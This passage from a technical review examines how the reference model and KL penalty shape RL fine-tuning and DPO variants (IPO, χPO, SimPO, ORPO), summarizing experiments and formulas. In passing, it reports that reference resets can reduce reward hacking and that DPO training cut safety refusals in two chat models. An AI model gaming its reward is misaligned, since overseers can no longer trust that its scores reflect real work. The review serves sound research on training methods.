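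| | Han and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | *Scaling Up RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Vision-language model | Model already trained to reason |
| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer, and format in some runs | Checks for five kinds of task |
| Length of training | 500 steps | 120 GPU hours (smaller model) | About 16,000 GPU hours |
| β | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Result without a penalty | Accuracy within 1 point | Format reward collapsed | Entropy fell sharply |

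### What could explain the split

Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models, which have to change a lot before they can reason coherently. Their own starting model could already do so, and a penalty helped keep its outputs coherent and varied.

That explanation fits Han and colleagues' result, but not a later one. Mittal and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models for 500 steps and a 4-billion-parameter one for 1,000, all on math and without a penalty. Training was stable and accuracy improved, so an already fine-tuned model doesn't always need a penalty to stay stable.

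The age of the training responses may matter more. Mittal and colleagues sampled new responses for every update, whereas Liu, Diao and colleagues made four updates from each batch. Later updates in a batch use responses that the current policy might no longer write, which can make training less stable. But old responses can't be the whole explanation, because *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch without a penalty.

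*DAPO* had other safeguards, including a change to clipping that keeps entropy up. *Scaling Up RL* found that both this change and an adaptive entropy bonus slowed the fall in entropy. A weak penalty seems to be one of several ways to keep training stable, and removing it does harm mainly when nothing else keeps training stable.

Run length probably matters too. Some of the problems in *Scaling Up RL* appeared only after long training, so a 500-step run might have ended too early to show them. But entropy fell early, so length isn't the only factor. The reward may also have contributed to the collapse that Liao and colleagues saw, since a policy that stops using the required tags loses the format reward all at once.

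That β = 0.0001 could make any difference is still surprising. Both papers give GRPO's usual estimator for the penalty. In the loss, this estimator pushes against newly common tokens by at most β, but it can pull much harder toward tokens that have become rare. If the policy has made a token 10,000 times rarer than it was under the reference model, the pull at β = 0.0001 is about 1 when that token appears, as large as a typical scaled reward. Such a penalty would do almost nothing until the policy had nearly lost a behavior, and then resist strongly. That could explain how it prevented a collapse, but luck in a single run could also explain the result.

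### Replacing the reference model in a long run

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model eventually blocks progress, because the penalty comes to dominate the loss and updates shrink. They therefore reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model can also reduce reward hacking.

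The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. The model's score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply when the team continued the first run without a reset. After they reset the reference model and continued with the same data and settings, validation scores kept improving. Later resets are harder to interpret because they often coincided with other changes, such as new training data, a penalty for responses that never ended, or more samples per prompt.

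Even the first reset changed both the reference model and the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients. Stale averages can destabilize training by themselves, so the recovery could have come from clearing them. Resetting only the optimizer in one run and only the reference model in another would separate the two effects.

There is also reason to doubt that the old reference model was directly holding back new skills. The penalty's maximum push of 0.0001 per token could hardly outweigh a clear reward for a new behavior. It might still matter once scores level off, when the pushes from good and bad responses largely cancel out and leave only the penalty's small, steady pull. The penalty could also produce occasional large updates toward abandoned tokens, which would fit the sudden jumps in KL divergence that the team reports. In that case, the reset would mainly have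 removed a source of instability.

### Relaxing the penalty where the reference model is unsure

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a case where success depends on a few tokens. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

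Before reinforcement learning, the model added two seven-digit numbers correctly 98.9% of the time and two eight-digit numbers 48.8% of the time. Most mistakes came when it had to copy the extra digit. It had not been trained on numbers that long, so it tended to leave a digit out and continue as if the number were shorter, and it never recovered from this mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues use the term "critical tokens" for choices like this, where the model is uncertain and the final answer depends on what it picks.

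An ordinary penalty resists change at critical tokens just as it does elsewhere. Their alternative multiplies the penalty at each token by a weight that depends on how certain the reference model was:

$$w=\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{m}$$

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. The fraction in brackets is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. The exponent m controls how quickly the penalty fades as this fraction falls. The main experiment used m = 150.

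The exponent has to be large because the model was almost completely certain about most tokens. On the critical tokens its certainty was about 0.13 lower. The weights for two illustrative levels of certainty are:

| Certainty of the reference model | m = 10 | m = 150 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.00005 |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

At m = 150, the penalty keeps most of its strength on routine tokens and disappears on critical ones. The model trained this way learned eight-digit addition better than one trained with the ordinary penalty. Its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose and stayed high, while under the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its starting level. Vassoyan and colleagues report these results as learning curves with wide error margins. Averaged over nine runs per setting, the weighted penalty did slightly better for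 exponents from 10 to 500.

Performance dropped drastically at m = 10,000, probably because the penalty nearly vanishes at that exponent, even on tokens where the reference model is 99.9% certain (see the table). So despite the paper's title, the gain in this task came from relaxing the penalty selectively, and ignoring it almost everywhere seems to have been harmful.

However, the ordinary penalty may have been too strong for a fair comparison. Its coefficient was 5, while a correct answer earned a reward of 1. If the two are on the same scale, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/5), or about 1.22. That would raise accuracy on two eight-digit numbers from 48.8% to only about 54%, so the penalty would block nearly all the learning that the task rewards. Vassoyan and colleagues report no sweep of weaker ordinary penalties, so it isn't clear that selective relaxation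 beats an ordinary penalty with a well-chosen β.

The rule also relaxes the penalty where the model is uncertain, on the assumption that change is wanted there. This works on addition problems, where the model was uncertain at exactly the points where it needed to learn. But a model can also be confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge, and the weighted penalty would then help preserve the mistake. In ordinary prose, a model is often uncertain because many words would fit, so the rule would relax the penalty on many tokens unrelated to the new skill.

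Models pretrained on longer numbers were initially better at handling one extra digit, but their performance tended to level off during reinforcement learning. Their remaining errors were mostly copying mistakes and were less regular than errors at critical tokens, so a rule aimed at critical tokens would probably help these models less.

### A constraint that moves with the policy

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with corrections. The policy writes a response, and the frozen reference model is told to copy whatever is correct and fix only the errors. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training adds an SFT loss that teaches the policy to write it. If the reference model copies the response unchanged, the reward is the same and no loss is added. The policy can therefore move far from the reference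 model without being penalized for the distance.

When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on dialogue and on programming problems with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence both leveled off early. With no constraint, reward rose at first and then collapsed. With the corrections, reward and divergence both kept rising.

This is fairly direct evidence that a fixed reference model can block learning that would still increase the reward, but Ma and colleagues chose the training conditions to show this effect. They raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty until training was stable again. At a lower learning rate, a weaker penalty might have prevented collapse and left more room to learn.

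They also added the corrections to *DAPO* and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Its average score on four Python benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with *DAPO* and 33.0% with the corrections. The paper's headline gain of 30.8% is relative to the starting model, and the gain relative to *DAPO* is about 13%. The listed settings for the *DAPO* run include a KL coefficient of 0.01, although *DAPO* as published has no KL penalty, so the comparison may not have been with unconstrained training.

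The corrections also give the policy information that a KL penalty does not. In the programming experiments, the reference model saw the reward before revising the code, and training kept only revisions that scored higher. In one example, the model fixed an indexing error in a failing program, which then passed every test. The policy was learning from extra solved examples, which could have raised its scores even if constraints had no effect. Training also took 48% longer. A fair comparison would give *DAPO* the same extra computing time, or the same number of additional solved examples.

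Like the usual penalty, the corrections apply only to training prompts, so they don't directly protect abilities the training task never uses.

### Does the penalty keep RLVR within the base model's abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve with enough attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both positions. Researchers who think RLVR only improves reliability cite experiments in which pass@1 rises but pass@k falls at large k. Those who disagree reply that these runs ended too soon, after only a few hundred steps.

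A KL penalty keeps the policy near the base model, but at the usual strengths it is too small to outweigh the reward for even a very rare solution, so it probably doesn't cause such a limit. At β = 0.001, moving all the probability to a solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts incurs a penalty of only 0.014, against a reward of 1.

Finding the solution is much harder. Even without the penalty, a policy that samples 16 responses per prompt, as in *DAPO*, would have to be given the prompt about 62,500 times to produce the solution once on average.

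Yao and colleagues derive this obstacle from the training rule. In a simplified setting with one token per response and no penalty, the average change in the score of token v, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big]$$

where η is the learning rate and A(v) is the token's advantage, meaning how much better its reward is than the average. If the advantages average to zero under the policy, this simplifies to η π(v) A(v). A token with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2 then has an average update of 0.1η. A better token with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 0.8 has one of only 0.0008η, which is 125 times smaller.

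They predict that training has two stages. At first, common tokens that earn some reward become more common, while the probabilities of rare, better tokens hardly change. Once a common token is close to certain, the average reward is close to that token's reward, so a better token has a clear advantage whenever the policy samples it. Long training could then expand what the model can do. In RLVR, though, this requires the common token to sometimes lead to wrong answers, because a rare alternative can't earn more than a token that always leads to a correct answer.

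Clipping further slows the learning of rare tokens. With the usual setting of 0.2, once a round of updates has raised a token's probability from 1% to 1.2%, training on responses that contain the token stops raising it until the next round. Reaching 50% therefore takes at least 22 rounds. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28, which reduces the minimum to 16. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty and still applies when developers remove the penalty.

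The experimental evidence for a limit is mixed. Yao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that only pushes down responses with below-average rewards:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | GRPO, below-average responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
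| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

The GRPO-trained model never fell below the base model on the math contests, but it did on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge that wasn't part of training. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice with up to ten options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer at least once in 256 tries. The drop shows that the trained model repeated the same wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to reason its way to the right ones.

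The last column shows that the choice of responses to learn from can affect how many problems a model solves in 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, the version that learned only from below-average responses solved 20 of the 30 problems, compared with 14 for ordinary GRPO. Lowering the probability of a common wrong answer spreads that probability over all the alternatives, including some the policy has never sampled. The comparison doesn't vary the KL penalty, so it can't show how much, if at all, the penalty limits the number of problems solved.

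Mittal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a penalty, and it beat its starting point on hard math contests at pass@1 and at pass@k for larger values of k. RLVR without a penalty therefore doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. But ProRL kept a penalty, reset its reference model, and reported new reasoning abilities after long training. Given both results, a weak penalty doesn't seem to determine whether training expands what a model can solve.

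A stronger penalty might block learning that was wanted. Mittal and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they lowered the penalty strength β, but much of that comparison used a sharpened reference model, which exaggerates the base model's preference for likely responses. Short responses are more likely than long ones because they contain fewer tokens, so a strong penalty with this reference model made responses too short. Some of the benefit of a lower β could have come from reducing this bias toward short responses. Mittal and colleagues don't report pass@k for matched runs with an ordinary KL penalty at several strengths, which would show more directly whether the penalty keeps a model from solving new problems.

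## What does the reference model do in DPO and its variants?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reference model supplies one fixed number for each training pair, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training pushes the same difference under the policy above that number. DPO's derivation starts from the same KL penalty as RLHF, but its loss doesn't measure drift on the responses the policy now generates. Probability can therefore move to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

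### From the penalty to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the closed-form optimum of the penalized objective and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference in reward:

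$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

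Δ_ref is the same log-probability gap under the reference model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that it is a constant offset for each pair. A developer can compute all the offsets before training and then unload the reference model. This avoids doubling memory use, a common complaint about reference models that appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

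The gradient shows how little the offset can do:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model affects only the weight in front of the brackets. It can make a pair count for more or less, but it can't change the direction of the pair's update, which always pushes toward a wider gap. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the penalty can outweigh the reward and pull the policy back.

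When training starts from the reference model, the sigmoid weight is 0.5 for every pair. At β = 0.1, the weight halves once the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 11 nats. At β = 0.01, that takes 110 nats. So β controls how far the policy can separate two responses before the pair has little effect on training.

The offset can also stop learning too early, before the policy favors the preferred response. Suppose the rejected response is 10 nats more likely than the preferred one under the reference model. By the time the two are equally likely under the policy, the weight at β = 0.1 has already fallen to 0.27. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this premature satisfaction. It may help explain why, in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a DPO-trained model gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability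 per token in only about half of its training pairs.

### What the loss leaves unconstrained

If the comparisons covered every possible response and the model could fit them exactly, minimizing the DPO loss would recover the penalized optimum. But real datasets cover a tiny fraction of responses, and the loss depends on the model only through the ratio of its probabilities for the two responses in each pair.

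Suppose that both responses start with a probability of 0.010, under the policy and the reference model alike. The table shows two possible results of training at β = 0.1:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Modeled preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.9959 | 0.59 | 0.526 |
| Preferred response rises | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 0.59 | 0.526 |

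In both results the preferred response is 40 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the middle row the preferred response has lost 60% of its probability, and about 0.016 of probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

The loss also doesn't depend on where that 0.016 of probability goes. If it spreads over all the other responses in proportion, the reverse KL from the reference model is about 0.012 nats. If it all goes to one response that started at one in a million, the KL is about 0.15 nats. A penalty measured on the policy's own outputs would be larger in the second case, but at β = 0.1 only by 0.014 of reward. The more important safeguard in RLHF may be that the policy would sample the new response and the reward model would score it, whereas DPO has no step that scores it.

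*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three possible responses. In the data, the first response is preferred to the second once, and the second to the first once. The loss is lowest when the policy makes those two equally likely. The policy can do this by giving each half the probability, or by giving nearly all of it to the third response, which is in neither comparison, and splitting the rest equally. The paper proves that a similar freedom exists in larger problems when the data leave enough comparisons undetermined. In a small simulation with a single training pair, DPO moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

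### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers the loss while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the answers that became more likely included "Yes". When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mostly to versions of "yes" with different capitalization or spacing. These figures are averages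 over ten prompts.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, because answers share internal features. Suppose one direction inside the model represents agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. An update that makes "No" more likely relative to "Never" shifts the model toward agreement, because "No" has the higher value. This shift raises "Yes" the most. The more similar the preferred and rejected responses are, the less of the update goes into what makes the preferred response likely.

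For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal representations along the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They divided a general preference dataset into groups by this score and trained on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss.

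Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often, but both models refused less often afterward. The models already refused most unsafe requests before this training. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

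In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model is the starting model, which refused most of these requests. A tight limit on how far the policy's outputs could move from the reference model's would have kept most of those refusals. The reference offset in the DPO loss did not keep them, because training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected refusals while making both less likely.

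Two changes prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate, and adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses raised it by less. Pairs with clearly different responses, drawn from a variety of other models, didn't cause the drop.

Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary DPO training, which has improved many chat models. Some fall in the preferred responses' probability is expected if the reference model has already gone through SFT on them. The responses are then roughly samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio under the policy is roughly minus the forward KL, which becomes negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that as this average fell, win rates first rose and then declined.

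### Over-optimization without a reward model

Too much DPO training can lower quality, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In the same 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, including DPO, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

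As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose, peaked and fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also fitted these curves well. With weak penalties, the models did best after training on about a quarter of the data. Larger models could move further from the reference model before getting worse. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implied rewards reliably predicted which models wrote better summaries, so developers can't use them to decide when to stop training.

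The best β can also be close to one that ruins the model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
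| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate text |

Earlier recipes for these models had set β to 0.1, which seems to have held back some wanted learning. But halving β from its best value pushed Tulu 2 below its starting score. At low β, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed enormously. The end-of-response token lost the most probability on average, so the models wrote longer responses.

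### Limiting the gap, or penalizing rare responses more

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's sigmoid loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1, the target is a gap 5 nats wider than the reference model's, and the gradient reverses if the policy goes past it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting when the data always prefer the same response, a case in which DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

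IPO limits the gap but doesn't control which responses gain probability. In the worked example, its loss falls from 25 to 1.7 when both responses become less likely, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data leave out some responses, a policy can minimize IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model.

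*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can also preserve the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 8 nats higher than the preferred one, a perfect fit at τ = 0.1 only reduces the gap to 3 nats, so the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely.

In the summarization experiments, IPO drifted less than DPO at the same settings, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimization. But Meng and colleagues found that IPO gained less than DPO on general chat. Without a comparison at equal gain, we can't tell whether IPO is more stable only because it learns less.

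Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence itself is too weak. Their method, χPO, starts from an objective that penalizes both the KL and the chi-squared divergence. Solving for the reward as before replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with a new function:

$$L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

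χPO also clips the difference inside the sigmoid. Unlike DPO, it distinguishes the two results in the worked example. Its modeled preference is 0.60 when both responses become less likely and 0.68 when the preferred one becomes more likely, so it favors the second result.

The mixed penalty's larger benefit is that it more tightly limits how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability above the reference model's. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply that probability by up to about exp(1/β), which is 22,000 at β = 0.1. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

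Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5. One rare response is worth 1 and another is worth 0, but the data contain neither, so training may get the two the wrong way round. A common poor response is also worth 0. The table gives the probabilities from the two closed forms at β = 0.1 when training has made that mistake:

| | Safe | Rare and good | Rare and overrated | Common and poor | Average true reward |
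|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | under 0.01% | 94% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

A larger β would help DPO in this small case, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version no β lets DPO match χPO. They also prove that χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any policy whose responses the reference model produces reasonably often. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a fixed range. The second assumption matters because χPO's loss, like DPO's, uses only the responses in the data.

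They tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the results:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform within the margin of error of each other. χPO mainly reduces the damage from a weak penalty or long training. It also drifted less from the reference model than DPO did at the same β, so part of its advantage comes from a stronger penalty. These results cover one summarization task, so they don't show whether χPO preserves unrelated abilities such as math.

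### Changing the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) keeps the DPO loss and updates the reference model during training, a method it calls trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). A soft update moves the reference weights part of the way toward the policy's, and a hard update is a reference reset every τ steps (τ here is a number of steps, not IPO's penalty strength):

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta\ \text{ every }\tau\text{ steps}$$

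After a hard update, Δ_ref equals Δ_θ, so every pair's weight returns to 0.5 and training pushes the responses apart again. The paper reports that TR-DPO gets higher quality scores than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the original model, even though one would expect this renewed push to make over-optimization worse. In the small simulation that Rafailov and colleagues designed, TR-DPO also moved less probability outside the data.

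Stopping DPO earlier would not have closed the quality gap. The result also fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding that reference resets can help in RLHF. But resets carry over mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the next round starts from the distorted policy, and the errors can grow.

A developer can also use a different, stronger model as the reference. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Mistral model's win rate rose from 16.3% to 20.3% when its reference was a better chat model from the same family, but fell to 15.4% when its reference was a much larger Llama model. Tulu 2, which comes from a Llama model, improved slightly with the large Llama reference but fell below its starting score with the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. *sDPO* (2024) similarly found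 that a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on preferences was a better reference than a stronger 70-billion-parameter one.

In these cases the reference model no longer represents what the developer wants to preserve. Its offsets act more like a separate estimate of how strongly the policy should favor the preferred response over the rejected one in each pair.

### Removing the reference model

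The cleanest way to test what the reference model contributes is to delete Δ_ref and keep everything else. Liu and colleagues did this with the Mistral model, tuning β separately for each version. Without the reference, the win rate was 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and the responses were about twice as long. They also proved that the reference-free loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy. This is in effect a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over all responses, which contains no information about good writing.

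SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, removes the reference model but makes two other changes. It divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|, and requires a margin γ between the two responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

SimPO's β is typically 2 to 2.5, which is larger than DPO's but not directly comparable, because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two responses of 200 tokens each, SimPO at β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability gap by 0.01, the same as the DPO β that worked best for Liu and colleagues' Mistral model.

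Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes the reference model and adds an SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the two responses, and λ sets the weight of the comparison term. The SFT term directly opposes likelihood displacement. If the responses in the worked example are 20 tokens long, lowering both their probabilities raises the SFT term by 0.046 and lowers the comparison term by 0.26 before weighting, so ORPO's total loss rises when λ is below about 0.18. ORPO therefore constrains the policy with the preferred responses in the dataset instead of the model's earlier behavior.

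Meng and colleagues compared these methods on two chat benchmarks. In the first pair of columns, the starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had gone through SFT on public data. In the second, it was an existing chat model, and the preference pairs came from its own responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, SFT model | Arena-Hard, SFT model | AlpacaEval 2, chat model | Arena-Hard, chat model |
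|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

SimPO scored highest on both benchmarks in both settings, even though it uses no reference model. Removing the reference model hurt results in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the model drifted toward very long responses. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO also favored longer, lower-quality text without its length adjustment, so the adjustment probably replaces part of what the reference model was doing.

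Whether ORPO outperforms DPO depends on how carefully the experimenters tuned DPO. *ORPO* (2024) reports a raw win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 for its best Mistral model, which corresponds to 14.7% after correcting for length. The corrected rate is higher than the 13.4% of an earlier DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.3% that Liu and colleagues reached by lowering β.

### Does the reference model reduce forgetting?

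The comparisons above measure chat or summarization, so they can't show whether a method preserved math or other abilities that training didn't target. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that compared forgetting with and without the reference model at the same preference gain.

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO doesn't need a KL penalty to prevent forgetting. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low, which they credit to a small learning rate, training prompts from many domains, and language models' own resistance to forgetting. This is plausible, since low learning rates also reduced forgetting in Marek and colleagues' experiments, but a low KL divergence shows only that the model changed little on the prompts used to measure it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* disagrees, citing evidence that dropping the reference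 model makes training markedly less robust.

The closest experimental evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO's loss to use only rejected responses, and SimNPO removes the reference model from NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO often moved far from the original model and lost much of its general usefulness, even with an added loss meant to retain it. This suggests that the offset can protect some of that usefulness by reducing the push on answers that have already become much less likely. However, unlearning is an unusually harsh test because it only pushes responses down, while preference training also has responses to push up.

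*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) follows models through several rounds of DPO on different kinds of preferences. Each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, but the evaluation measures every preference gap against the original base model. This shared baseline makes the rounds comparable and can show whether new preferences erase old ones, which is a separate question from whether DPO erases math ability.

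The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Liu and colleagues' two losses differ only in Δ_ref, so a researcher could train the same starting model with each loss, choose checkpoints with equal length-controlled win rates, and test them on math, coding and factual questions. Adding χPO, and DPO with an extra SFT loss, would show whether a stronger divergence penalty or a direct pull toward good responses better protects these abilities.

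## Does the penalty preserve safety training, and does it preserve faults as well?

A KL penalty can preserve a good part of a model's safety training during SFT, but it preserves the reference model's faults in the same way. Safety training teaches a model habits such as refusing dangerous requests and admitting what it doesn't know. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken those habits. The KL penalty counteracts this by penalizing movement away from the safety-trained model, whether that movement would weaken a good habit or a bad one.

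### Fifteen kinds of behavior

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how training on math or programming affects 15 kinds of behavior, including refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, agreeing with users who are wrong, stereotyping and accepting shutdown. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using both SFT and GRPO. SFT changed the scores by 5.0 points on average and GRPO by 1.5. About half of the changes under SFT were improvements.

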